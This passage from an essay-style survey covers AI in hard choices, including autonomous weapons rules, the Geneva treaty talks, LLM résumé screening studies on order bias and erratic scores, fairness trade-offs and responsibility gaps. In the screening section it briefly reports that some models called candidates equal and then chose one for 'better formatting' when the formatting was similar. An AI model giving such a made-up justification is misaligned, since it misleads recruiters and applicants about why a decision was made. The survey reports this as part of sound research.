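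Zając could reply that soldiers also act on incomplete information, and that an army can restrict where and how long a weapon operates until the possibilities become manageable. Zając and the ICRC would both allow a weapon to attack warships on an empty sea, and they agree that no weapon should judge for itself whether civilian harm is excessive. They disagree about a tank near a farmhouse, where Zając would permit an attack below the limit and the ICRC would not permit the weapon to operate at all. The ICRC's rule is easier to check, because an inspector can more easily find out whether an army sent a weapon into a village than whether 2 was a reasonable number.

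The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised a different objection in 2015, arguing that even a weapon that always chose the right target would not act for the right reasons. They compared it to a soldier who obeys the rules of war but kills out of racial hatred. Many people would object to sending such a soldier to war, even if he never hit anyone he shouldn't.

One reply is that a weapon has no motives, so it cannot have bad ones. We don't object that an artillery shell lacks the right reasons, because the person who fires it can have them. Zając similarly holds that the decisions belong to the weapon's programmers and commanders. This works well when a general has approved a strike on a particular rail link. It is less convincing when a commander has only set in advance how many civilian deaths to accept for each kind of target. A commander who accepted two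 deaths for a tank had a reason to allow deaths of that kind, but never considered this farmhouse or who lived there. Artillery crews often know just as little about the people near their targets, so the objection may also apply to much ordinary warfare. Even someone who accepts the objection has to weigh the machine's lack of reasons against any lives that a more accurate weapon would save.

Both objections are separate from the concern that nobody would be held responsible for an unlawful strike. The UN human rights office has also raised that concern, according to A News.

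### The negotiations in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2019 the convention's group of government experts affirmed that human judgement is essential to ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law. The statement does not specify whether a person must judge each strike or may judge a whole class of targets.

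Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, the experts reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it should be binding. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, urged governments to use those elements to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. The groups complained that some states had used the convention's consensus procedure to block progress.

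The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, the newspaper adds that most countries supported a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one.

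Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had backed a call for negotiations the month before.

The instrument's content will matter as much as its legal form. If states adopt the ICRC's restriction of autonomous weapons to places without civilians, these weapons should rarely raise a question of proportionality, and a numerical value for human life will have no lawful use in them. If states only restate that commanders must exercise human judgement, an army could still argue that it met this requirement by choosing that value.

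## Ranking job applicants

In hiring, an employer can use methods that would be impractical or unacceptable in combat, such as stopping to ask a recruiter or drawing lots. The appropriate method depends on what the software compares at each stage and how trustworthy the result is.

### From the first question to the shortlist

PSG Global Solutions recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, describe how it handles online applications:

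1. An algorithm scores each application by how much detail it contains, and the firm drops those below a threshold.
2. A recruiter or an AI voice program interviews the remaining applicants for 10 to 20 minutes. It starts with practical matters, such as whether they can work changing shifts, and moves on to career goals, experience and education.
3. The applicants take a test of English and analytical skills.
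4. A recruiter reviews the interview and the test results and decides whether to make an offer.

The first step favours people who write a lot, so a terse applicant with ten years' experience can lose to a talkative beginner without anyone comparing their merits. A strict requirement, such as being able to work nights, involves no weighing of merits, because fluent English can't make up for failing it. At the last step, the recruiter has to weigh experience, spoken English, salary expectations and the risk that the applicant will soon leave, although these have no common unit.

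Some employers also let software do this weighing. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tests six kinds of answer that a language model can give about applicants: pass or fail, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two people, and a ranking of four. One job description is for a software engineer who must know the database language SQL and ideally Docker, a tool for packaging programs. The checklist only records whether a résumé shows evidence of each skill. For the other five kinds of answer, the model has to decide how much a missing skill matters and whether another can make up for it.

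An AI interview also narrows the pool of applicants before anyone compares them. In an experiment described in *Better Together* (2025), all 4,323 applicants for four jobs were invited to an AI interview that would give recruiters a report on their skills, but only 1,108 completed it. Those who did may have wanted the job more, but the interview took 30 to 40 minutes, so some of the others may have lacked the time.

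### What 0.90 against 0.89 tells a recruiter

In Sahlgren and Laitinen's example, software might score Alex's hiring-worthiness at 0.90 and Bill's at 0.89. Suppose it also gives Connie 0.89.

If Regan is right that merit is exact, and the software measures it perfectly, Alex is the best hire. The margin is tiny, but the company has no reason based on merit to choose anyone else.

If merit comes in grades, as Hsieh proposes, all three may be equally good hires. The number of grades depends on what Hsieh calls the resolution of the comparison. Recruiters might begin with two grades, "suitable" and "unsuitable", then divide the suitable applicants more finely. With enough grades, 0.90 and 0.89 would fall into different ones. The company therefore has to decide how fine a comparison the job needs before it can tell whether the gap matters.

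If Chang is right about parity, the gap of 0.01 matters between Alex and Bill but not between Alex and Connie, who are on a par. The software ranked Alex above Connie only because it had to put someone first. A recruiter who sees only the three scores can't tell which gap matters.

Comparing candidates in pairs does not solve this problem if the employer then turns the results into a single list. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model which judges pairs correctly can rank a whole pool by *topological sorting*, which lists each candidate above anyone judged worse. Suppose the model correctly finds that Alex+ is better than Alex and that Connie is neither better nor worse than either. The sort can then put Connie first, second or last, since all three lists have Alex+ above Alex. If the company interviews the top two,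 Connie gets an interview on only two of the three lists.

Real scores are also much less precise than the second decimal place suggests. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best matched a model's scores to its own pass-or-fail verdicts was 53 out of 100 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A score of 60 would therefore normally mean a pass from the first and a fail from the second. In an extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B scored the same weakened résumé at 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers found no significant overall difference between the two groups of surnames, so this may be erratic scoring rather than systematic bias. Either way, if a model's scores can move by 23 points for no good reason, a one-point difference cannot justify a decision.

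### How stable the rankings are

Castleman and colleagues tested nine language models on résumés written for 186 real job advertisements. They started with a résumé that met every requirement, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. The better candidate in each pair had all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more. The models could pick a candidate or decline to choose.

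When two résumés differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 picked the better one 98 or 99 per cent of the time, depending on which of two models had written them. This fell to 83 or 90 per cent when they differed by only one. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better on these close pairs, at 87 and 93 per cent, and Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, at 44 and 50 per cent.

The researchers also made pairs with identical qualifications but different wording and different hints about race and gender. The correct response was to decline to choose. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined in 99 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 98 per cent, but Gemma 3 12B declined in 37 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B in 18 per cent. Some models described the candidates as equally qualified and then chose one for "better formatting", although the formatting was similar.

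Rankings can also depend on the order in which a model reads the résumés. Roy and colleagues made 15 versions of a résumé for each of 14 jobs and showed pairs of them to four models in both orders. Every model picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest candidate did best when listed last. An employer who enters applications in order of arrival could therefore favour people who applied late.

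Models have improved since Castleman and colleagues ran their tests, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. But neither study tested how models handle a hard choice. In both, a stronger candidate differs from a weaker one by having something extra, as Alex+ differs from Alex. A model could get every such pair right, decline to choose between identical candidates, and still treat Alex and Connie as an exact tie. To test for that, researchers would need to take candidates with different strengths, such as one who knows SQL but not Docker and another who knows Docker but not SQL, and then improve one of them slightly.

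### An experiment with real applicants

The best evidence about AI interviews comes from PSG's own recruitment. Between March and June 2025, Jabarian and Henkel randomly divided 67,056 eligible applications for entry-level customer service jobs into three groups. They assigned 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice program and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 applicants choose between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

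Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73 per cent received an offer, compared with 8.70 per cent of those assigned to a human interviewer, a relative increase of 12 per cent. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to stay for at least a month. PSG's recruiters had not expected this, and nearly half had predicted lower retention.

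The recruiters knew who had done each interview, and gave higher scores to people the AI had interviewed. The share of people offered jobs who started and stayed rose slightly. It should have fallen if the recruiters had simply been more lenient. The AI covered more topics on average, which may have helped recruiters spot suitable people they would otherwise have missed.

Staying for a month is part of merit in this job. Recruiters assess how likely applicants are to leave, and by one estimate up to 60 per cent of American call-centre workers leave each year. But people may also stay because they have no better offer, and a patient, skilled worker may leave because of a long commute. The revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the productivity of the people hired did not fall, which makes it less likely that the AI helped PSG find people who would stay but do the job badly. In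 hiring the technology company's ethicist, recruiters would learn almost nothing from a month's stay about whether Connie had been a better choice than Alex.

PSG also avoided comparing applicants. It had a steady supply of vacancies, so recruiters asked only whether each person was good enough. That removes the choice between Alex and Connie, but recruiters still have to weigh each person's different merits together. It may be hard to say whether an applicant with excellent English and no experience is good enough, and somewhat better English may not resolve the doubt.

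*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns against generalising from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says that voice AI in its present form probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. In the experiment, 5 per cent of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to a machine, and 7 per cent had technical problems. Still, 78 per cent of the applicants who had a choice preferred the AI. The experiment is good evidence that software can gather information about applicants well, but it did not test whether software should decide between them.

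### "Roughly the same qualifications"

When neither candidate is clearly better, an employer may want to choose the one from an underrepresented group. Finland's Non-Discrimination Act can allow this, because under section 9 "proportionate different treatment that aims to promote de facto equality" is not discrimination (quoted in Nieminen, *Positiivinen erityiskohtelu*). Guidance from the country's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman states that an employer can select such a person from among applicants with "roughly the same qualifications" (quoted in Sahlgren and Laitinen).

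Sahlgren and Laitinen propose three conditions that a hiring decision must meet to count as positive action of this kind, whether or not it is justified:

- *Formally equal assessment*: the employer judges both candidates by the same criteria, which for software means one model and one cut-off.
- *Absolute sufficiency*: the chosen candidate is good enough for the job, regardless of who else applied.
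- *Imprecise equality*: the chosen candidate is roughly as well qualified as the one the employer passes over.

They argue that three common ways of correcting bias in software all fail to meet these conditions. Suppose an employer has one vacancy and normally requires a score of 0.80.

It could set *separate thresholds*, such as 0.75 for the underrepresented group and 0.80 for everyone else. Someone with 0.77 would then be good enough in one group but not in the other, so the assessment is not formally equal and the method fails the first condition. An employer can lower a threshold without changing the weights of the candidates' merits, contrary to Sahlgren and Laitinen's further claim that different thresholds imply different weights.

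With *separate models*, the software might give publications more weight in one group than in the other. The two models would then measure different things, and a score of 0.85 from one need not mean the same as 0.85 from the other, so this approach also fails the first condition.

*Relabelling borderline cases* comes closest. The employer uses one model and one threshold, then changes "reject" to "accept" for members of the underrepresented group who narrowly missed the threshold. But suppose this adds a candidate who scored 0.79 to a list that already includes someone who scored 0.81. If there is only one job, the method doesn't determine who gets it. It never compares the two candidates, so it would have accepted the one with 0.79 even if the other had scored 0.97.

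Sahlgren and Laitinen point out that a comparative rule is missing, such as choosing the candidate from the underrepresented group whenever two candidates' scores are within a certain range. If the range is 0.05 and all candidates have passed the same threshold, a candidate from that group with 0.86 would beat someone outside it with 0.90 but lose to someone outside it with 0.92. On a single scale, this gives the same ranking as adding 0.05 to the score of everyone in the underrepresented group. The employer still has to justify choosing 0.05 rather than 0.03 or 0.10.

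The meaning of "roughly the same" also depends on how merit works. On Regan's view, only a further reason such as equity could justify choosing someone with slightly lower merit. If merit comes in grades, the employer may choose either of two candidates in the same grade, and Sahlgren and Laitinen wonder whether a candidate one grade lower might also qualify. On Chang's view, the employer could choose between candidates who are on a par by committing to equality.

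Parity would make the rule quite different from a fixed bonus. A gap of 0.04 between two philosophers might show that one is better, but the same gap between a philosopher and an engineer might not. Sahlgren and Laitinen note that on both the grades view and the parity view, an employer who uses positive action never has to hire a worse candidate.

Parity doesn't fit the ordinary meaning of "roughly the same qualifications" very well, although the reading is attractive. Alex and Bill are the obvious example of two people with roughly the same qualifications, since their records differ by a single paper. Yet on Chang's view they are not on a par, because Alex is better. If the Finnish rule allows an employer to choose Bill over Alex, it allows the employer to hire someone slightly worse for the sake of equality.

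Finlex's translation of the Non-Discrimination Act lists age, origin and disability among the grounds of discrimination, but not gender, which the Equality Act covers. According to Fondia's *Prohibition of Discrimination, Equal Treatment Non-Discrimination Demand in Recruitment*, an employer discriminates under the Equality Act by passing over a "more merited" person of the opposite gender. If Alex is a man and Bill a woman, a difference of one paper could matter legally. But if Connie is a woman and is on a par with Alex, neither is more merited than the other.

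### Which kind of fairness

Employers also have to decide what it means for the software to treat groups fairly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, examine three conditions for scores that estimate a probability. Applied to the probability that an applicant is suitable, they are:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in each group who score 0.8, 80 per cent are suitable, and likewise for every other score.
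- *Balance for the positive class*: suitable people have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: unsuitable people have the same average score in both groups.

Each sounds reasonable, but software can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have the same *base rate*, meaning the same share of suitable people. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants in group A are suitable, and 32 of 100 in group B. The software gives only two scores:

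| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants scoring 0.8 | 50, of whom 40 are suitable | 20, of whom 16 are suitable |
| Applicants scoring 0.2 | 50, of whom 10 are suitable | 80, of whom 16 are suitable |
| Average score of suitable applicants | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Average score of unsuitable applicants | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated because, in both groups, 80 per cent of the people who score 0.8 are suitable, as are 20 per cent of those who score 0.2. But if the company interviews everyone who scores 0.8, a suitable person has an 80 per cent chance of an interview in group A and only a 50 per cent chance in group B.

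The company could try to equalise these chances by also interviewing 60 per cent of group B's low scorers, chosen at random. Suitable people in group B would then have an 80 per cent chance too. But this would create another inequality, because about 62 per cent of the unsuitable people in group B would get an interview, compared with 20 per cent in group A.

A little algebra shows why better engineering can't remove the conflict. Let p be the share of suitable people in a group, g the average score of suitable people and u the average score of unsuitable people. If the scores are calibrated, the group's overall average must equal p:

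p × g + (1 − p) × u = p

The two balance conditions require g and u to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation holds for both only when g = 1 and u = 0, so the software would have to identify every suitable person with certainty. If p is the same in both groups, the company can meet all three conditions by giving everybody the score p, but identical scores would not help it choose between applicants.

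The base rates may also be wrong. A company usually learns who was suitable from its managers' assessments of past staff, and if those managers judged group B too harshly, the figure of 32 is too low. Overall equality can also hide differences within a group. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a public employment service where results were equal overall but differed by salary and age.

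Goodman claims that the competing definitions of fairness are on a par, partly on the grounds that fairness is an "essentially contested concept". The philosopher W. B. Gallie used this term for concepts whose meaning people can dispute with respectable arguments without ever settling the matter.

The theorem doesn't support that claim by itself. It shows that a company can't have everything it might want, but that is also true when one option is clearly better. Long disagreement doesn't show that nobody is right, either. Goodman would need something like the small-improvement test, which would mean checking whether the choice between two definitions stays open when software following one of them becomes slightly more accurate.

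Sahlgren and Laitinen reply that the definitions are like job applicants. People can test them, compare their strengths and look for better ones, with overall fairness as the covering value. Perhaps fairness gives priority to the worst off, and this settles which measure to use. Some of the conflicts may also be temporary, since they depend on differences between groups that better access to education and training could reduce.

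The reply seems right that Goodman has not ruled out a correct answer, but it doesn't supply one. The best measure may depend on what the employer uses a score for. A manager who reads 0.8 as an 80 per cent chance of success needs calibrated scores. A company deciding whom to interview may care more that suitable people in both groups have the same chance of an interview. If so, the choice between the two measures is sometimes easy, because they suit different tasks. The choice may well be hard when a single score has to serve both purposes.

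### Grades, lotteries and referral

An employer could ask the software for a shortlist by grade, with everyone in the top grade listed in no particular order. This avoids presenting a gap of 0.01 between scores as a reason to prefer one candidate. It works only if the software gives candidates different grades, and *You Are Rejected!* (2025) found that language models may not do this. GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat gave every candidate "Strongly Recommend", while seven other models gave every candidate "Recommend with Reservations".

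Grades can also hide differences that a model has detected. In Roy and colleagues' study, MiniMax-M3 gave a software engineer's résumé an average score of 72.0, which fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications. The model still passed both versions every time. A company would do better to collect detailed scores, test them on its own vacancies and then set the grades itself. The company should also take Alex off the list if Alex+ has applied, even if both are in the top grade.

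A *lottery* among near-equal candidates gives each of them a chance. It also avoids the bias that can arise when a model has to choose. When Castleman and colleagues made models choose between equally qualified candidates, several models favoured some groups, and White men tended to have the lowest selection rates. GPT-5 showed almost no difference. A fair lottery would have removed the problem for every model. Shuffling the order of the résumés is not a proper substitute, because a model that favours the last one it reads can still choose a weaker candidate.

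But someone still has to decide who enters the draw. If it includes everyone within 0.01 of Alex, Bill gets a chance at Alex's expense, even though Alex is better. A company that uses a lottery also gives up the authorship that Kozlovski wants companies to keep. That loss is greater when hiring the ethicist than when filling one of a hundred identical call centre posts.

Chang proposes *referral*, in which a recruiter decides between Alex and Connie. Castleman and colleagues favour letting models decline to choose when the stakes are high. The main drawback is extra work for staff. In the median model, 93 per cent of the failures to pick the better candidate came from declining to choose rather than picking the worse one. On pairs based on real résumés from Reddit, GPT-5 picked the better candidate 87 per cent of the time and needlessly declined in nearly all the rest. Llama 3.1 8B picked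 the better candidate 66 per cent of the time, declined 21 per cent of the time and chose the weaker one about 13 per cent of the time.

Staff can deal with many referrals if software takes over other work. At PSG, 131 recruiters assessed the applicants in the experiment, and 43 of them handled 90 per cent of the applications. A separate problem is whether recruiters in that position use their own judgement or just follow the software.

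Referral is the best of these methods for the ethicist's job, because the recruiters can compare two files properly and the company has a reason to make the choice itself. To fill many similar posts, a company could use grades to exclude people who are clearly less suitable, then draw lots if too many remain. A recruiter would still need to check the people just below the cutoff, where a small scoring error matters most.

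### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act classifies software for recruitment and candidate selection as high-risk, as DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* explains. The resulting duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in June 2026 the European Parliament and EU ministers adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, that postponed them. According to Leaseurope, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which include most recruitment software.

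Forkast reports that the postponed duties include risk management and human oversight. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot took effect as planned on 2 August 2026. A recruitment chatbot in the EU must therefore already tell applicants that it is a machine, but the rules on how employers use it to screen them do not yet apply.

Existing laws give job applicants some protection. The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In Finland, the ban on discrimination covers the whole recruitment process, from the job advertisement to the salary, according to the Finnish Institute of Occupational Health. An applicant can claim compensation even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Connie could go to court now if software marked her down because of her origin,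 but discrimination law would probably not help her if the software put her 0.01 behind Alex only because it had to put somebody first.

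## Who answers for the choice

Suppose Connie asks why she didn't get the job. The recruiter may say the software put her second, and the supplier may say the employer chose the settings. Perhaps neither knows why a difference of 0.01 should have mattered. A *responsibility gap* is a harm that someone seemingly should answer for, though nobody meets the conditions for blame.

### How the gap opens

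Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for what happens only if they control it, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes this control to the user through the operating manual. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

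This arrangement breaks down when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that adjust themselves to the flow of passengers. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the firm a lot of money. Nobody programmed the lifts to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the lifts had changed their own settings. Occasional errors are unavoidable because the lifts learn by trial and error. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

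Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It has made no targeting error, and it has reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners, but they don't justify the killing. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

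- The programmers built a system to make its own decisions, and the more it does so, the less fair it is to blame them for what it decides.
- The officer who sent the aircraft would sometimes have to answer for actions that no officer could control.
- The machine acted, but nobody can punish it.

Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death. He regards this as the least respect an army owes its enemies. A dead soldier's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were.

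The argument applies only to a machine that is independent enough to excuse its makers but not independent enough to be blamed itself. Many weapons that select their own targets are not like this. Sparrow accepts that "fire and forget" missiles raise no new ethical question. If a commander sets a weapon to attack tanks whenever it estimates no more than two civilian deaths, and it does so, the commander controls the trade-off in Matthias's sense, though not which farmhouse is next to the tank.

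### Answering for the system

The usual reply is that people answer for putting the machine to work. Some philosophers compare the machine to a trained animal. A dog's owner decides to let it off the lead, even without deciding that it will bite. On this view, being unable to predict a machine may be a reason to blame the person who used it. Matthias partly agrees, since he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without a proper warning.

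This works well when someone deployed a system carelessly. It works less well when an army has tested a weapon thoroughly, used it only where the tests applied, and still killed the wrong people, because nobody may have done anything wrong. Matthias points out that society already accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault and spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons that make it normal for nobody to be responsible.

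Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, which they call a "blank check". Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks instead to the chain of command, where responsibility is already divided among many people. A general who had accepted responsibility in advance could reasonably be expected to explain a strike, apologise or resign. Prison would be harder to justify, because agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty. Dividing responsibility avoids putting all the blame on one person, but it can leave the victims' relatives with ten officers who each answer for a small part.

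*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a European Commission report on driverless vehicles that distinguishes an accountability gap (nobody to explain the harm publicly), a culpability gap (nobody to blame) and a compensation gap (nobody to pay). An insurance fund can close the compensation gap and leave the other two open. Daniel Tigard, one of the sceptics Danaher discusses, thinks that if no person or machine is a fitting target of blame, nothing is missing, because the demand for a culprit was misplaced. He may be right about culpability, but a victim's relatives would still want an explanation.

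The explanation for a hard choice often lies in the weights. One of Matthias's examples shows this, though he uses it to argue for a responsibility gap. A program looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Its designers have made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias thinks nobody can justly blame the programmer for a false alarm, and that seems right. But the false alarms are the expected result of a trade-off that somebody chose, and that person can explain why they chose it. Whoever decides how many points a liver patient loses per mile can likewise explain that decision.

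Sometimes a person sets the weights without treating them as an ethical choice. Wang describes how an autonomous car chooses its path by adding up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and other aims. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios until the car drives reliably, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk. The engineers had control, so the gap Matthias describes does not arise, but they have no good answer ready for an injured cyclist. When a program learns its weights from past decisions, perhaps nobody chose them, and the people who deployed it have to answer for not finding out what they were.

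Matthias has since emphasised power more. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore every rule. This differs from the problem with the lift, because a powerful company may have all the control that responsibility requires and still escape the consequences.

### When neither option was wrong

Sparrow's aircraft does something plainly wrong, whereas a machine that settles a hard choice may not. If neither Alex nor Connie was the better hire, the company made no mistake in choosing Alex, and Connie cannot blame anyone for the result itself.

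She may still have a complaint about how the company chose, even if she can't show that Alex was a bad choice. The company might have preferred the shorter surname, let a supplier with no authority make the decision, or treated the choice as hard when she was clearly better.

The rejected candidate can also ask for an explanation. "You scored 0.01 less" is true but misleading, because it suggests the company had found a reason to prefer Alex. "We thought neither of you was better, and we decided to be a firm that puts research first" is a real explanation from someone who can defend it. "We thought neither of you was better, so we drew lots" is also honest. In a hard choice, a lottery can therefore leave the loser better informed than a precise ranking.

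This fits one of the two senses of responsibility that Matthias mentions. In one sense, responsible people should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked. In the other, they are fitting targets of reactions such as resentment and gratitude. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that much of the debate about machines depends on an older dispute about how much these reactions matter. If the company had chosen properly, Connie's resentment would be out of place, but she could still reasonably ask her question.

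An explanation matters much more when the choice kills someone. If an army bombs a bridge and kills three civilians, when it could have cratered a road and killed nobody, the families can ask why, even if no court would call the deaths excessive. It would be an insult to tell them that the weapon selected the bridge.

### Sparing people the burden

Danaher thinks a responsibility gap can sometimes be a good thing. His concern is with *tragic choices*, in which moral obligations conflict and whatever you do leaves one of them unmet. A doctor with time to save only one of two patients faces such a choice. Danaher follows Bernard Williams, who likened moral conflicts to conflicts of desire rather than conflicts of belief. If you believe you married on a Friday and the calendar shows it was a Saturday, you lose the false belief. But if you choose Aruba over a summer in New York, you may still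 want New York. Likewise, something of the doctor's obligation to the patient who died remains.

Tragic choices overlap with hard choices but are not the same. Choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona can be hard without being tragic, and choosing between saving one patient and saving five may be tragic even though saving five is clearly better.

Danaher describes three ways of coping. People can persuade themselves that nothing tragic is happening, which spares them distress but depends on ignoring the truth. They can take responsibility, which develops their character but exposes them to guilt and unfair blame. Or they can delegate the choice, which usually just moves the distress to somebody else. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatising material so that users don't have to.

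A machine feels no distress, so delegating to it could remove the burden instead of moving it. But this works only if people don't then blame the doctor for the machine's choice. Danaher therefore wants society to accept a responsibility gap in some of these cases, provided the system is reliable and people have openly discussed whether the choice is really tragic. He suggests social insurance funds could compensate anyone who suffers serious unexpected harm.

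The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci holds that people who delegate a choice keep their responsibility for it. If a hospital's managers would have to answer for dividing its budget themselves, they should also have to answer for it when they let a machine do it. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field so that they no longer have to decide. But an arbitrator can give reasons, and can lose the job for taking a bribe. The farmers have therefore handed the choice to someone who answers for it, while the managers have not.

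Danaher also considers "agency laundering", in which an organisation hides its part in a decision behind a machine. His example is Facebook, which pointed to the complexity of its algorithm when people found that it had helped advertisers target antisemites. He accepts that dishonest people could call any awkward decision tragic, and thinks open discussion beforehand is the main protection against this.

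Another of Danaher's suggestions would weaken that protection. Programming a trade-off usually forces people to spell it out, which may increase their burden. He replies that designers can build systems that don't reveal how they balance the considerations, and that this may sometimes be better for tragic choices. The managers might feel less burdened, but nobody could tell whether the machine had settled a tragic choice or had let patients die to save a little money. This is a serious risk because software cannot yet reliably tell hard choices from easy ones.

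It also helps if a person bears the burden of choosing. A doctor who dreads choosing between two patients has a strong motive to demand another ventilator, but a machine has no such motive. Someone who regrets a decision may also apologise, look after the people it hurt and check whether it was necessary.

The doctor at the bedside still doesn't have to carry the guilt alone. A hospital can adopt a triage rule or a lottery in advance and name the people who answer for it. The doctor then follows it and doesn't have to decide whose life matters more. This gives the doctor most of the relief that Danaher wants, and the family can still ask the people responsible to explain the choice.

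### The person in the loop

Chang proposes that machines refer hard choices to people. This settles who answers for a choice only if the person really makes it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use advice when identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, who gave an answer, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were more prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that a short course on AI could make operators more confident in it without making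 them better at catching its mistakes.

An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, so an operator can at least look for evidence that the advice is wrong. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, examined a choice that can't be checked this way. In it, 528 people chose among applicants for 16 kinds of job, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. The White, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates had matched qualifications. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, people chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. Taking a test of their unconscious associations first made people more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes, by up to 13 per cent.

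The matched candidates were meant to be equal, so this was not quite a hard choice. But it shows what may happen when the files give no reason to prefer one candidate and the software favours one anyway. Each participant could defend each decision, because the person they chose was as good as the others. The pattern across those decisions was indefensible, but a recruiter who sees one vacancy at a time can't see it.

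A person who approves such recommendations may take the blame for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. Danaher notes that Elish applies the idea to automated driving, where people may blame a car's user, who had no say in its design. A recruiter who approved a recommendation could be in the same position.

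A person needs time, information and authority to really make a decision. A recruiter who has to clear two hundred flagged pairs in a four-hour morning has 72 seconds for each, hardly enough to read two files. The pressure can be worse in war. One Israeli officer told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military says that its analysts must examine each target independently.

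The recruiter needs to see both files, not just the machine's favourite, and should know why the software flagged the pair and which weights would favour each candidate. It would also help to record a first opinion before seeing any recommendation. The recruiter must have the authority to reject both candidates or ask for another interview, and must not lose a bonus for disagreeing with the software too often. Someone who lacks any of this information or authority is in a poor position to answer for the choice, whatever their job title.

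These conditions are hard to meet, so relying on them is difficult. Matthias remarks that if a human expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the cancer program. Sparrow expects the pace of battle to push people out of the loop, because a weapon that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't. An employer can slow down more easily than an army, so it has less excuse for using a reviewer who is unable to check decisions properly.

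### Who answers for a lottery

If nobody has time to decide properly, the machine could pick at random, which Wang thinks would partly excuse it. If a robot's random number generator sends it down the High Street, the robot's aims don't explain why it went that way.

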